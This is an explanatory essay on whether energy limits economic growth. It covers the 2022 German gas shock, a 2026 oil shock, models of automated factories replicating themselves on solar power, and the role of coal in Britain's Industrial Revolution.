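In early 2022 Germany bought about 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia, and gas supplied 27 percent of its primary energy. Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann and colleagues forecast that losing this gas would reduce German output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cut-off could destroy the economy. Russia reduced its deliveries from June and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) compared the forecasts with the outcome. Moll and Schularick had worked on the forecast of 1 to 3 percent, so they were partly judging their own work.

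The forecasters disagreed mainly about substitution. With gas at 1 percent of total spending, the production function above implies that a 20 percent cut in gas lowers output by 20 percent if the elasticity of substitution is zero, 2.7 percent if it is 0.05, and 0.2 percent if it is 1. Even a very small ability to substitute therefore prevents most of the loss, because the economy spends so little on gas that it can use a great deal of other inputs to replace it.

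Engineers and executives tend to underestimate this ability because they look at one process at a time. A glassmaker may be unable to change its furnace overnight, but a bottler can buy glass from abroad, and a customer can buy a different product. The elasticity for a whole economy can therefore be well above zero even when every plant needs a fixed amount of gas. It also rises with time. Some German glassmakers, for example, eventually switched their furnaces from gas to oil.

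Bachmann and colleagues extended the cost-share rule to large shocks. In their version, output falls by roughly the percentage cut in the input multiplied by the average of its spending share before and after the shock. If the input is hard to replace, its price rises sharply and its share rises too, so the change in the share reflects how serious the bottleneck is. They considered a 30 percent cut in gas imports that raised the share from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, which gives an output loss of about 1 percent. The share actually rose from about 1 percent to about 4 percent.

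Between July 2022 and March 2023, German gas use was 20 percent below its average for the same months of 2019–21. Industry used 26 percent less and households and small businesses 17 percent less, while power stations used almost as much as before. Extra supplies from Norway, the United States and elsewhere replaced most of the Russian gas. GDP grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by about 0.4 percent and 0.1 percent in the two winter quarters. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, metals and paper fell by close to 20 percent, but they made up only about a sixth of industrial production, and output in the rest of industry fell only slightly. BASF cut ammonia production in Germany and made more at its plants abroad.

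This is strong evidence against the claim that output must fall in proportion to gas supply. It also makes a loss of 12 percent implausible, because the economy would have had to grow by around 12 percent without the cut-off. The precise loss is harder to establish, since we can't observe how Germany would have done in 2022 if Russian gas had kept flowing. Moll and colleagues also think the biggest gap in the original forecast was that it left out weaker consumer demand.

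The episode is less useful for judging the importance of energy as a whole. If nothing had replaced the missing gas, a 20 percent cut in a fuel that supplies 27 percent of primary energy would have reduced total energy use by about 5 percent. With Kümmel and Lindenberger's weight of 0.44, this implies a 2.3 percent loss of output, within the range Bachmann and colleagues forecast. With a weight of 0.05, the loss would be 0.3 percent. The German figures aren't enough to distinguish clearly between the two weights. Importing ammonia also moves the energy use to another country, which the world as a whole can't do.

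The extended cost-share rule casts some doubt on Kümmel and Lindenberger's example of the 1973–75 oil crisis, when US industry used 7 percent less energy and produced 5 percent less. Even if energy's cost share had tripled from 5 to 15 percent, the rule would give an output loss of only 0.7 percent. Moll and colleagues point to other causes of the downturns that followed oil shocks, such as changes in monetary policy and the collapse in car sales as households cut spending. Kümmel could answer that the rule still assumes prices reflect what energy contributes.

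### The oil shock of 2026

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran disrupted the world's oil supply. The Strait of Hormuz, which had carried roughly a fifth of the world's oil, closed on 28 February 2026. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) reports that crude oil shipments through it fell from 16.1 million barrels a day to 1.9 million in March. The International Energy Agency estimates that world oil supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, and that demand in the second quarter was down by 5 million, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Stocks covered part of the shortage. The agency expects demand for the whole year to average 102.3 million barrels a day, a fall of 2.6 percent, according to Cui (2026) in a Chinese-language report for Xinhua.

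*AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026, although oil has cost more than $100 a barrel. Growth was 3.5 percent in 2025, according to *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (Al-Monitor, 2026), which adds that low-income countries remain more vulnerable. If output had to fall in proportion to oil use, the world economy would have shrunk, so the oil shock confirms that economies can use less oil without producing proportionately less.

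The fall in oil use doesn't settle energy's weight in production any better than the German case does. Oil supplies roughly 30 percent of the world's primary energy, so the fall amounts to about 0.8 percent of all energy. With a weight of 0.44, this would reduce output by 0.35 percent, close to the slowdown in growth. With a weight of 0.05, it would reduce output by 0.04 percent. But the IMF thinks heavy investment in AI offset much of the shock, which would hide a larger loss. High oil prices also reduce demand for other goods, which would make the effect of the missing energy itself look larger than it was.

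### Can output grow without more energy?

Relative decoupling means that energy use grows more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling means that output grows while energy use is flat or falling. Relative decoupling is well established. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) found that between 1960 and 2015 world output grew roughly in proportion to primary energy production raised to the power 1.48. Doubling output therefore took about 60 percent more energy.

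Hein and Rudelle assume that this relationship will hold for centuries and conclude that a limit on energy would also limit GDP unless the two largely decouple. But their equation makes output depend on energy alone, so it implies that growth stops whenever energy use stops rising, whatever happens to technology. The data can't show whether this is true, because world energy use rose through most of those 55 years.

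The American record is more encouraging. Output and fossil energy use grew together for about two decades after the Second World War. Känzig and Williamson show, with data up to 2022, that since the 1970s output has kept growing at the same exponential rate while energy use has grown far more slowly. If energy efficiency kept improving at the 2.44 percent a year that Hassler and colleagues measured after 1973, and other inputs kept pace, output could grow at that rate on a constant supply of energy, doubling about every 29 years.

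That could continue for a long time, but perhaps not indefinitely, because efficiency has physical limits. However, GDP measures value, and a better medicine or chip may take no more energy to make than the one it replaces. For output to grow forever on fixed energy, such improvements would eventually have to provide almost all the growth. This would break no physical law, but no country has yet shown that it can sustain such growth for centuries.

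An economy that grows by building more machines has less room to decouple output from energy use, since twice as many machines of the same design need twice as much energy to run. Cheap energy would also weaken the incentive to save it. In the United States, energy-saving technology barely improved while fuel was getting cheaper before 1973, and improved faster when prices rose. If solar power made energy abundant, firms would probably let their energy use rise almost as fast as output, and growth would then depend on how fast the energy supply could expand.

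## The view that automated factories could multiply on solar power

People who expect very fast growth after full automation point out that factories make solar panels, so an economy could expand its energy supply along with everything else by putting enough of its output into panels. On this view, growth depends on how quickly all the machines, factories and power stations together can build a second set of themselves.

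### From von Neumann's model to robots in the desert

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first presented at Princeton in 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow. In his model, industries make goods from one another's products, as when steelworks need machines and machine-makers need steel. He assumed that labour and natural resources could expand without limit, that doubling every input doubled output, and that the economy reinvested everything beyond its workers' basic needs. Full automation would make the assumption about labour roughly true, because factories could build the machines that replaced workers.

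Suppose process i uses an amount aᵢⱼ of good j and produces bᵢⱼ of it, and the economy runs that process at intensity xᵢ. If the economy keeps the same mix of processes, it can grow in each period by the factor

α = the lowest value, over all goods j, of (Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ)/(Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ).

Each ratio divides the amount of a good the economy makes by the amount it uses, so the good with the lowest ratio limits how fast the whole economy can grow. Growth is fastest with the mix of techniques that makes this lowest ratio as high as possible. Von Neumann proved that the maximum growth rate has a single value, which depends only on the available techniques and equals the interest rate. If α is below 1, the economy can't replace what it uses up.

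In 1980 a NASA summer study considered a factory on the Moon that would grow from a seed of about 100 tons. The chapter on it, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), discusses closure, which is whether such a system can supply all its own materials, parts and assembly techniques. A factory that makes 99 percent of its parts but imports its computer chips can grow only as fast as the chips arrive. The chapter proposes finding such gaps and redesigning the system step by step to remove them.

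The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a version for deserts on Earth in 1995. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes their colony of small specialised robots, called auxons, which would dig up topsoil, separate its elements in furnaces at up to 2,300 °C, and make more robots and solar panels from them. The colony would need only sunlight, dirt and air, and would double every three to six months. Lackner and Wendt relied on common elements because extracting rare ones would mean processing far more soil, which would take more energy and slow the colony's growth.

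Bass reports in *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine article about the proposal, that a colony of a million square kilometres could produce 25 times the world's electricity output at the time, and that developing the system would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. At one doubling every six months, a colony the size of a football field would cover about 5,600 square kilometres after ten years and North America after about 16, though Bass suggests it could cover the continent in ten. A more serious weakness, according to Freitas and Merkle, is that Lackner and Wendt didn't try to show that the colony could make all its own parts, including furnaces, heat sensors and a chip plant, from the elements in the soil.

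In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson added machine workers to a standard growth model. In his model, computers at first make human workers more productive, but eventually do most jobs themselves. Growth then becomes at least ten times faster, because machine workers can be built faster than people grow up.

### Maximum growth in a two-product economy

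A toy economy that makes only machines and electricity shows how the maximum growth rate works. Each year, a machine uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and builds either another machine or one array of solar panels. An array generates 400 MWh a year. A tenth of the machines and arrays wear out each year, and raw materials are free.

Suppose the economy starts with 80 machines and 20 arrays. The arrays generate 8,000 MWh, exactly what the machines need. The machines build 80 units a year. Ten replace worn-out units and 70 add to the total, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.70 a year. If each new unit starts work as soon as the machines finish it, the doubling time is 0.69/0.70, or about one year.

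Growth is slower with any other mix. With 90 machines and 10 arrays, the arrays can power only 40 machines, and the growth rate drops to 0.30. With 60 machines and 40 arrays, every machine runs but more than half the electricity is wasted, and the growth rate is 0.50.

If an array generates v MWh a year, the best mix gives a growth rate of v/(100 + v) − 0.1. Building an array takes about 111 MWh, including the energy to make up for wear on the machine that builds it. An array lasts ten years on average, so its EROI is 10v/111.

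| Output of one array (MWh a year) | EROI | Arrays as a share of all units | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36 | 20% | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 18 | 33% | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9 | 50% | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 80% | 0.10 | 6.9 |
| 11 | 1 | 90% | 0 | never |

Growth stops when EROI falls to 1, as the biophysical economists would expect, but it slows well before the net energy cliff. When EROI falls from 36 to 9, the net share of energy output drops only from 97 to 89 percent, while the growth rate drops from 0.70 to 0.40. Growth slows this much because half the units now have to be arrays, which generate electricity but don't build anything.

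### Binder's estimate for American industry

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the same kind of calculation for 398 American industries. He combined the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out. He assumed full automation but no other new technology.

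In Binder's model, robots and computers replace the workers. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The $30,000 price is a projection for mass production, and Binder estimates that current humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can do the mental work of more than a hundred people. That number depends on the computing power of the human brain, for which plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

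The results also depend on how many hours a week factories run. The table gives doubling times in years.

| Use of factories | Free labour | Robots and computers included | Robots and computers ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

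If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises by less than a factor of two, because robot manufacturing and data centres together make up only about 2 percent of output in the central case. But this test covers only part of the uncertainty about computing. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, growth would be slower than in the last column.

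In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1 to 17 percent of output and construction from 5 to 20 percent. The calculation leaves out most consumer services. Binder therefore estimates how fast factories, machines and materials could double, rather than how fast GDP or living standards could.

He then lowers the around-the-clock rate of 0.79 a year to account for several factors. If mines and wells need twice as much equipment per unit of output, the rate falls to 0.70. If they need ten times as much, it falls to 0.32, almost entirely because of oil and gas. More expensive metal ores have little effect.

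Construction delays slow growth because capital in an unfinished factory produces nothing. The average delay is about half the construction time, since builders add materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, the growth rate falls from 0.70 to 0.59 per year, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years.

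Consumption has a larger effect, because every house or meal uses output that could have gone into another factory. In a standard economic model of how people choose between consuming and saving, it reduces the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, so the economy would double every 2.2 years. This is still far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

### Switching to solar power

Growth would be slower without fossil fuels. Binder modelled an economy in which electricity replaces all fossil fuels and comes from a single source. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage at 2023 costs, the maximum growth rate is 0.37 a year, compared with 0.79 for the present energy mix. At the costs he expects for 2035, it is 0.49. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), an article for general readers, therefore gives a doubling time nearer two years than one for an economy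 that gives up fossil fuels.

Batteries cause more than half of the slowdown. Without them, the rate at 2023 costs would be 0.61, but the economy would have power only while the sun shone.

Binder's combined estimate of 1.2 years is therefore too optimistic for an economy that runs on solar power and batteries. He says that doubling the equipment needed for mining and fuel extraction also accounts for the switch to renewable energy, but this lowers the rate only to 0.70, nearly twice the 0.37 he calculates for solar with batteries. That lower figure also leaves out construction delays and consumption. If consumption slowed a solar economy in the same proportion as in his main estimate, the economy would double about every three and a half years, and construction delays would lengthen that time slightly.

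### Starting from today's economy

Even with full automation, the first doubling would take longer than later ones. The United States has many restaurants and offices but relatively few factories that make machine tools, and it would have to build more of these factories before it could grow at the maximum rate. Binder modelled this change using a simpler table of 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides each year what to build while people keep consuming at least as much as they do now.

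Machinery and metal production can double within months because they are a small part of the economy today. Energy takes much longer because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment per unit of output. Binder finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

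The four-year figure is for power stations like those of 2017, which mostly burned fossil fuels. A transition that relied on solar panels and batteries would probably take longer, because they need more capital to supply the same amount of electricity. How long it took would also depend on how large the solar industry was when full automation arrived.

### How much faster could other production methods be?

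A well-known weakness of input-output tables is that they assume each product always needs the same inputs. A tonne of steel, for example, is assumed to take as much coal, machinery and office space as it did in 2017. Economists who expect firms to respond to prices would consider this unrealistic, especially if labour became almost free.

In the third part of his series, Binder argues that fixed recipes make his estimate too low. Automated firms wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or drivers' cabs. They could also use cheap robot labour to save on equipment. A steel mill of 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne, so its methods might suit an economy short of machines but with plenty of robot workers. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate of American industry, with labour treated as free, has more than halved since 1947.

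After letting industries choose among old and new methods, he estimates a rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling in four to eight months. Construction delays make further gains difficult. If each dollar of capital produces a dollars of new capital a year, and new capital takes L years to start work, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a·e^(−gL).

With a delay of six months, the growth rate g is 0.70 when the productivity of capital a is 1, and 1.13 when a is 2. Doubling a therefore raises g by about 60 percent, whereas without a delay it would double g.

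The case for removing offices is strong, and removing them alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 when construction is as fast as Binder thinks automation would allow. Other parts of the estimate are much weaker. For example, Binder asked an AI model to judge how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment by making it less durable, and he acknowledges that no measurements support its answers. He also didn't recalculate the effects of resource depletion, so four to eight months is not an estimate for a solar economy.

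### How fast could robots double?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar result with much simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They estimated the doubling time of robots, their term for all machines that can do physical work, assuming today's hardware and plentiful AI to control it.

Davidson and Hadshar prefer to estimate how fast factories could double by comparing the value they produce with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022 American manufacturing added value equal to about 48 percent of its buildings and equipment, so matching their full value would take about two years. Doubling would take longer because some of the added value pays human workers and building factories quickly costs more. But automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could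 make doubling two to four times faster. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

Their other method starts with a worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. But a growing robot industry would also have to build new factories and recover their cost in one or two years, instead of the current ten. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then roughly halve it because robot makers would no longer have to pay people for mental work.

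The first method leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, and electricity generation needs far more capital per dollar of output than most manufacturing does. Binder's tables include these industries, so his estimate is more reliable. The agreement between the two estimates is also weaker evidence because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting this method.

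Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate from cost trends in other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. They argue that the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they can't make steel or computer chips, so they are weak evidence about industrial machines.

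### Objections and replies

Most economists forecast far slower growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare generative AI with earlier technologies that raised productivity over long periods and consider its eventual effect uncertain. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that rich countries struggle to sustain even 3 percent growth. But those countries have always had a limited supply of workers, so their history is poor evidence about an economy that can manufacture workers. Binder argues that forecasts of slow growth amount to predictions that full automation won't happen. That is mostly right, although an economy could also automate fully and grow slowly because its people or government preferred to.

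**Tasks that resist automation.** Production can often go no faster than its slowest step. A robot crew could build a factory in a month and then wait a year for the one inspector who can approve it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this idea to explain why better machines have not already made growth explosive. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. In an early version of their forecast, automation raises output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, though growth becomes explosive later.

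Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it. Production could then grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, and by that time machines would probably be able to do the remaining task too. This assumes that most people can learn the task, and the shortage would come much sooner if it took rare skills. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so even if most people could learn the task, an economy that doubled every two years would reach the limit in about nine years.

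**Chip supply.** Every robot needs computing, and advanced chips come from a small number of complex factories that take years to build and bring into full production. Chips make up a small share of spending, so the economy can afford to build many chip factories at once, but waiting for them to be ready could still delay growth. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how robots could eventually build and run chip factories themselves, including mining the materials. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to slow growth in the early years than to limit it permanently.

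**Accuracy of the tables.** The economist Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output analysis, used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that the method works when an economy changes moderately, but weaker evidence for a calculation in which machinery's share of output rises sixteenfold. The tables also measure transactions in dollars and group many products together, so they can hide a part or material that an automated economy would struggle to make. NASA's problem of closure therefore still applies, although an economy as large as the United States already makes most of what it needs.

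**Lack of demand.** Growth could slow if people did not want all these goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling every two years, however, tenfold growth would take less than seven years. After that, growth would need another motive, such as new kinds of consumption or competition between countries. Binder emphasizes competition, because a country that reinvested everything would soon outproduce one that reinvested half. If both started at the same size and could grow at up to 0.80 a year, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

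**Regulation.** Governments could refuse to permit robot factories or the solar farms that power them. Binder thinks this would delay growth but not prevent it, since the profits would be enormous and factories could move to whichever country allowed them. This is plausible for factories in general, but a few governments could more easily slow growth everywhere if the most advanced chips still came from only a few places. Binder's fastest estimates also assume that automation removes all the time now spent on permits, which would require a change in the law.

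One person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because a maximum growth rate is how fast an economy could grow if people devoted it to growth, and they may want other things.

### What the view assumes about energy

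Binder's main calculation uses fixed recipes, so an industry can't use extra machines to make up for a lack of energy, and the model would stop growing if its energy supply stopped growing. In this respect he is closer to the biophysical economists than to most growth economists. He reaches a different conclusion from the biophysical economists because factories in his model can build more power stations as well as more machines.

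For this to work with solar power, panels, batteries and the grid must pay back their cost fairly quickly. In the fourth part of his series, Binder puts the payback time of solar electricity at about 1.6 years, far longer than for machine tools. His figures come from market prices, and someone who believes those prices understate the energy needed to build a solar power system would expect slower growth, as in the lower rows of the toy economy's table.

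Electricity must also be able to replace fuel in almost every industry. Binder assumes that one unit of electricity can do the work of three units of fuel, so the switch raises total electricity use by only 42 percent. That ratio is reasonable for vehicles but too generous for many furnaces, which need nearly as much energy when they run on electricity as when they burn fuel. Chemical plants that use oil or gas as a raw material would also need a substitute.

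Factories also need electricity whenever they are running. Binder's solar estimate is based on factories running around the clock, but four hours of batteries would not power them through a winter night. They would need more storage, another source of power or long daily shutdowns, each of which would slow growth. Binder acknowledges that a real grid would need storage, transmission and backup that he hasn't modelled.

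Finally, the thousandth solar farm must cost little more to build than the first. In Binder's estimates, mineral shortages have little effect for the first few doublings. But ten doublings would make the economy about a thousand times larger, and we can't tell from what American industry bought in 2017 whether there would be enough land, sunlight and materials for another doubling after that.

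## Did fossil fuels cause industrial growth?

The Industrial Revolution is the main historical test of whether energy limits growth. From the late eighteenth century, Britain's output began to grow faster than its population, while coal replaced wood, muscle and running water. If a shortage of energy had been limiting the economy, coal should account for much of this growth. If knowledge and skill mattered more, Britain without coal would have found other ways to heat its furnaces and power its machines, and would have grown nearly as fast.

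Coal was replacing firewood in England and Wales long before steam engines used it. Firewood supplied about 80 percent of the fuel burned there in 1560 but only about 25 percent by 1700 (Stern, Pezzey and Lu, 2020, *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*). Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* attributes this early switch to demand for heat in hearths, brick kilns, breweries and glassworks. Two inventions then gave coal new uses, though both took decades to spread. In 1709 Abraham Darby smelted iron ore with coke, a purified form of coal, instead of charcoal, and in 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of mines.

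### An economy bounded by land

The historian E. A. Wrigley called the world before coal an organic economy. Apart from wind and water, its energy came from plants, as wood for heat, food for workers and fodder for horses. All of these needed land, so a country that wanted more fuel had to give up some food or wool. Wrigley argues in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that the yearly growth of plants could never have supplied enough energy to make iron on a large scale or to run railways.

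*Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) quotes his best-known figures. Smelting 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal required felling 100,000 acres of woodland. Replacing the energy in the coal that Britain mined in 1800 would have required woodland on 15 million of the island's 57 million acres, or 11 million of 32 million acres for England alone. By the 1820s, the woodland needed to match British coal would have covered the entire island.

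These figures measure how much coal Britain burned, which was more than it strictly needed because coal was cheap. If fuel had been expensive, people would have heated fewer rooms, built better stoves and made less iron, so losing coal would have hurt them less than losing the produce of 15 million acres. But saving fuel could only have postponed the problem, because coal use kept growing while Britain's land area was fixed.

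### Expensive labour and cheap coal

A shortage of land explains why coal was valuable, but not why anyone invented machines to use it. In *Why the industrial revolution was British*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2011) argues that British wages were very high by international standards and energy was very cheap, so British firms gained by inventing machines that used fuel and capital in place of workers. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they made sense only where coal was very cheap. Engineers then improved them in small steps until they were worth buying where coal was expensive, which would explain why the machines appeared in Britain first and spread later.

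Energy in the early 1700s was moderately priced in London and Amsterdam and extraordinarily cheap in Newcastle, beside the mines, according to Allen's comparison as described by The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology. In a summary for VoxEU, Allen adds that energy cost more on the European continent and was particularly expensive in China. *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869* (Clark and Jacks, 2004) reports that a ton of coal cost about 23 shillings in London in the 1740s, 17 of which paid for shipping and tax. An engine in Newcastle could therefore burn nearly four times as much coal as one in London for the same money.

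The historian Kenneth Pomeranz uses coal to explain why Britain industrialised before China. China had plenty of coal, but it lay in the north, far from the rich trading regions of the south. British coal was shallow and close to cities. Pomeranz gives equal importance to colonies and overseas trade, because cotton grown on American land saved Britain the land it would have needed to produce its own fibre. Coal and imported cotton both relieved the shortage of land that Wrigley describes.

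Stern and colleagues turned these ideas into a model economy that makes some goods with wood, whose supply is fixed, and others with coal, which is available in any amount at a fixed price. Customers can easily switch between the two kinds of goods. As the population grows, wood becomes scarcer, coal-based production expands, and inventors earn more by improving machines that use coal. If wood starts out abundant and the population grows slowly, inventors may keep improving wood-based methods, and growth eventually fades. The model roughly reproduces British history from 1560 to 1900, although coal use rises 250-fold instead of the actual 700-fold and incomes begin to grow too late. Stern and colleagues chose some parameters to fit that history, so the model shows that wood scarcity could have directed invention towards coal but doesn't prove that it did.

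The direct evidence on prices and invention is mixed. *Factor prices and induced technical change in the industrial revolution* (Otojanov, Fouquet and Granville, 2022) found that British firms responded to changing prices largely by adopting labour-saving methods, as Allen would expect. But *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) compared the 41 counties of England and found that the textile industry grew where wages had been low in the 1760s and where many people worked as mechanics and toolmakers. Those two factors and access to markets explain 70 percent of the variation in textile employment, while nearness to coal explains none of it.

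This is a serious problem for any account in which coal started the Industrial Revolution, because textiles were its leading industry. Early spinning machines needed little power, and most of them got it from water. Fernihough and O'Rourke reproduce estimates of all the power installed in Britain:

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | All sources (horsepower) | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 170,000 | 21% |
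| 1830 | 165,000 | 350,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 2,300,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 9,842,000 | 98% |

Steam supplied about a fifth of Britain's power in 1800. Power from other sources never exceeded 240,000 horsepower in any of the years covered, while total power grew 58-fold. Water power could start the cotton industry, but coal supplied almost all the power added after 1830.

Kelly and colleagues think coal also contributed indirectly. For centuries it had given British metalworkers cheap heat, and they had learned to make watches, tools and castings that few other countries could match. Some of those craftsmen later built the textile machines, so even a cotton mill driven entirely by water could have depended partly on coal.

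### How much would losing coal have cost?

The historian Joel Mokyr attributes the Industrial Revolution to useful knowledge, meaning what people knew about nature and techniques and how readily they shared it. He thinks resources influence which inventions people pursue but don't make people inventive. Without coal, he writes, "the ingenuity applied to using it would have been directed towards replacing it". He also notes that Ireland imported British coal at two to two and a half times the British price. Fuel was at most 4 percent of costs outside metalworking, so expensive coal raised Irish costs by no more than a tenth, and low Irish wages should have more than offset this.

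Deirdre McCloskey, another economic historian, argues that growth took off when people began to respect merchants and inventors and let them try new things. She objects to explanations based on a single resource, because people can usually find a substitute at a modest cost. British output per head rose more than fivefold between 1560 and 1900, and losing a few percent of income to a costlier substitute would hardly have changed that.

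Clark and Jacks estimated how much England would have lost without its own coal. Coal owners received only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of national income, so England earned very little from possessing the coal. If the same coal had been in Ireland or the Netherlands, and shipping each ton to England had cost as much as shipping it from Newcastle to London, the extra transport would have cost 3.9 percent of English GDP.

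Clark and Jacks also consider a more drastic case, a Europe with no coal at all. In the 1860s English households burned about 22 million tons a year, worth 2 percent of GDP. An acre of managed woodland produces as much heat each year as 0.87 tons of coal, so replacing household coal alone would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all of England's farmland. Clark and Jacks therefore assumed England would import firewood from the Baltic at about twice the price of coal, which would have cost households another 2 percent of GDP. Industry used the other 65 percent of the coal, and supplying it with wood would have added at least 4 percent of GDP to the cost. They think ironworks and other heavy users of fuel would have moved abroad instead, which would have reduced the loss. According to Fernihough and O'Rourke, the version published in 2007 puts the total loss at no more than 4 percent of GDP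 as late as the 1860s.

The calculation is sound for a modest rise in fuel prices, but it is much weaker for the whole economy. If households used 35 percent of the coal, England burned a total of about 63 million tons. Replacing it with wood, at 0.87 tons an acre, would take the yearly growth of about 72 million acres of woodland, more than the area of Britain. Clark and Jacks accept that such demand would have raised the price of Baltic wood, but they don't estimate by how much. Moving ironworks abroad wouldn't solve the problem, because if all of Europe lacked coal, they would need wood there too.

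The estimate also holds technology fixed. Stern and colleagues object that this leaves out the effect of scarcity on invention. If fuel had cost twice as much, fewer people might have spent years improving steam engines, and the loss would have grown with each missed improvement. Mokyr would reply that the same people would have improved something else, such as waterwheels. The estimate can't settle this disagreement.

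Clark and Jacks do have good evidence that coal alone was not enough to start an industrial revolution. The coal was there well before 1760, and output could have expanded as soon as people had enough use for it. Annual output from the north-eastern coalfields grew twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, yet the real price at the pithead rose only moderately. Landowners leased their coal for about a tenth of its selling price. If they had expected deeper mines to be much more expensive, they would have held back the easy coal until its price rose. A cartel of mine owners even paid £300 a year for 42 years to keep one colliery closed, which would have made little sense if easy coal had been running out.

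### Cities near and far from coal

Fernihough and O'Rourke tested coal's importance with the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900. If the new coal-using technologies mattered, cities near coalfields should have grown faster than others after those technologies arrived, but not before. Their basic equation is

ln(population) = city effect + year effect + β · ln(proximity to coal) · A,

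where A is 0 before the new technologies arrived and 1 afterwards. Proximity is 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres to the nearest of 124 major coalfields. The city effect allows for cities that were always large, and the year effect for growth common to all of Europe. Further terms allow for national borders, access to the sea, soil and other influences.

People might have dug mines near existing cities because they could sell the coal there, which would make coal look more important than it was. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore repeated the test using the distance to rock from the Carboniferous period. This rock contains much of Europe's coal, and its location doesn't depend on where people built cities.

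Being near coal had no clear effect on a city's size before 1750 but a large effect afterwards. The effect appeared later outside the United Kingdom, as we would expect if the technology spread from there. This is strong evidence that coal influenced where industry grew. It is compatible with the findings of Kelly and colleagues, which cover textiles when most mills still ran on water power.

Fernihough and O'Rourke also estimate that coal technologies explain about 60 percent of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900. This figure is much less reliable, because a city on a coalfield may have grown by attracting people who would otherwise have moved to another city. A comparison between cities can't separate this relocation from growth in the total city population.

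Their calculation of the share is also a problem. They subtract β · ln(proximity) from the logarithm of each city's population, which is equivalent to placing every city 10,000 kilometres from the nearest coalfield. That distance comes from the 10,000 in their definition of proximity, which they chose for convenience. If they had used 1,000, β would be the same but the estimated effect on a city 100 kilometres from coal would be half as large. The 60 percent figure therefore depends on an arbitrary choice, though the finding that coal began to matter after 1750 does not.

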